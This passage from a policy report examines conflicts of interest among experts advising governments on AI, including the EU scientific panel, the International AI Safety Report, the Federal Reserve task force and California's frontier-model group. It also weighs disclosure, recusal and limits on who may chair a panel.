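Most of the panel's members work in academia, according to the European Commission, and anyone can download their declarations from its website. But the Commission takes technical measures to keep the declarations out of search results, so someone who searches for a professor's name may not find them without already knowing about the panel.

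Abstentions could also unintentionally make alerts harder to approve. The regulation's preamble calls for a majority of the panel's members to approve an alert, which would mean 31 of the 60. If ten members had to abstain because of ties to the developer, the alert would still need 31 votes from the other 50, or 62 percent. Abstaining would then have the same effect as voting against the alert, which is presumably what the developer would want. The panel could avoid this by requiring a majority only of the members allowed to vote.

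### The International AI Safety Report and the UK

Yoshua Bengio chairs the large group of mainly academic writers who control the text of the International AI Safety Report, which many governments support. Companies including Google DeepMind and Anthropic commented on a draft of the first full report, published in 2025. This process lets the writers use the companies' knowledge without giving company staff a vote on the conclusions. Readers can't tell from it whether the writers themselves have grants or shares from AI companies.

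Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU's. He runs LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI, and has no job at a frontier lab. But a government that consults all three bodies may think it has three independent opinions when he helped shape all of them. Declaring every member's company ties would not remove this overlap.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, grew out of a taskforce chaired by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. When he took the post in 2023, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Hogarth was not an academic, but a government could ask the same of a professor who owned shares in a lab.

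### Charles Jones at the Federal Reserve

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at Anthropic, is ineligible for the EU's panel because he works for an AI provider, but he could join the UN's if he disclosed his job. The Federal Reserve made him one of the three leaders of its task force on productivity and jobs. US law requires most federal advisory committees to have a balanced membership and to guard against undue influence from special interests, but it exempts the Federal Reserve.

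His job could bias his advice in more than one direction. Forecasts that AI will raise productivity could help Anthropic attract investors, while forecasts of mass unemployment could lead to regulation that costs it money. But both kinds of forecast imply that AI is extremely important. The conclusion that AI will change the economy only slightly would probably suit Anthropic least, so his judgment would be most open to question on how large the change will be.

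There is no evidence that the job at Anthropic has changed Jones's views. According to Tiku, he and the two other economists whom Google and Anthropic hired in mid-2026 had all published research on the potential economic benefits of highly advanced AI before they joined. Jones might have given the Federal Reserve the same advice from Stanford. But Anthropic could have made his views more prominent by hiring him.

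Recusal would not work well here. A scientist can step aside when a panel discusses one company's model, but AI's effect on the economy is central to the task force's work. The Federal Reserve could instead have consulted Jones as an expert witness and chosen leaders who did not work for a lab. It would still have had his knowledge, and he would have had less influence over the task force's questions and conclusions.

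### The "Path" article and California

Academics can also influence governments without an official appointment. In September 2024, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, arguing that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before committing to far-reaching policies.

Casper and colleagues objected that five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not disclose. Joelle Pineau was Meta's vice president for AI research. The others had co-founded companies that regulation might affect: Fei-Fei Li (World Labs), Percy Liang (Together.ai), Ion Stoica (Databricks and Anyscale) and Gaël Varoquaux (:probabl).

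In October 2024 the authors responded by adding a note that several of them had "unlisted affiliations" and that the article gave only their personal views. They did not name the people or the companies, so a legislator who read the note would not learn that one author was a Meta executive. A later version appeared in *Science* in 2025. The journal required authors to declare relevant ties from the previous five years, a stricter standard than the original web article had met.

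Many AI researchers would already have known about these ties, since Pineau's job and Stoica's companies were public. But the article was about policy, and its intended readers were less likely to know. Casper and colleagues are right that the omission mattered, because a company facing regulation can benefit from a demand for more evidence.

The omission does not show that the five authors' ties shaped the argument. Casper and colleagues identified no such ties for the other 12 authors, who reached the same conclusion. The article also called for more testing, incident reporting and monitoring of AI, which could be costly for companies. Casper and colleagues also take a side in the dispute, since they favour laws that would force companies to reveal more about their systems.

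When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most capable AI models, he argued that regulation should be based on empirical evidence. He then chose Fei-Fei Li to help lead a group of experts on frontier models. World Labs, the company she had co-founded, was developing its own AI models.

In its final report in June 2025, the group recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, and it supported outside testing and whistleblower protections. It seems unlikely that Li's company dictated these recommendations, but the report alone doesn't show whether a group led only by people without company ties would have asked for more.

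### Whether governments need experts with ties

The usual argument for accepting ties is that governments would otherwise lose the people who understand AI best. Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, made this case in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, before the EU chose the panel's members. He wrote that the best researchers often have links to industry through grants, policy work or contracts to test models for weaknesses. He thought this acceptable if a decent number of members had no such links and the panel was impartial as a group. He worried more about filling the panel with generalists, who in his view had produced mixed results on earlier EU expert groups.

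The ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) took the opposite view, quoting the public health scholar David Michaels, who wrote that a conflict of interest "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." The ICCL warned that companies could sue to overturn decisions based on the advice of a panel that was not impartial, and cited a pharmaceutical case from earlier that year. It thought the Commission could easily find enough good academics without conflicts. If the Commission could not, the ICCL suggested putting experts with ties on the EU's separate advisory forum, which represents industry and other interests.

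The number of applicants partly supports the ICCL's position. The UN had about 65 candidates for each seat, and Zenner reported hundreds of applications for the EU's 60 seats. Not all of them will have been qualified, and few will have worked with unreleased models. But the EU filled every seat without using anyone employed by an AI provider, even though it had to reserve at least 48 seats for nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Excluding current employees therefore seems feasible. Whether a panel could also exclude everyone with a grant, free credits or a past job at a lab is less clear, because the EU did not try.

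Zenner's suggestion that a panel can be impartial as a group works better for some decisions than for others. If one member has a grant from Google and another from OpenAI, their interests may roughly cancel out when the panel compares the two companies' models, but they won't when it considers a rule that would cost both companies money. On those questions, the balance has to come from members with no ties to any lab.

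A panel can also learn from people in companies without making them members. The EU's panel can hold hearings. With the support of a third of its members, it can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. The UN's panel has no such power but may consult outside experts informally. Neither method fully replaces membership, because a member can spot mistakes in a draft that the panel would not have thought to ask a witness about.

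The InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, warns in its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* that allegations of bias can undermine a report by one of its expert panels, however competent the panel is. Similarly, a government that appoints an outstanding scientist with shares in a lab as an adviser may get better advice but find that fewer people accept it.

There are three less drastic alternatives to excluding everyone with ties:

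- **Itemised disclosure** costs a panel little expertise. It lets officials choose someone else to draft advice about a company that has funded a member. It also lets outsiders check those choices, but only if the declarations name each company and the type of support.
- **Recusal by topic** is most useful when advice concerns a single model. A professor with a Google grant can step aside from a decision about Gemini and still advise on other matters, although a decision about a rival's model may also affect Google. For questions about the whole industry, recusal would exclude the professor from most of the discussion.
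- **Limits on chairs** exclude very few people. A chair helps to decide what a panel discusses and who drafts its advice, so a conflict there can affect more of the panel's work than an ordinary member's. A panel needs only one or two chairs, which makes it hard to argue that nobody without a tie to a lab could do the job.

The EU's chair and vice-chair must meet the same conditions as other members, so neither can be an employee of an AI company. The UN requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, but it has no rule against choosing someone who works for a lab. It could bar lab employees from co-chairing and still keep them on the panel.
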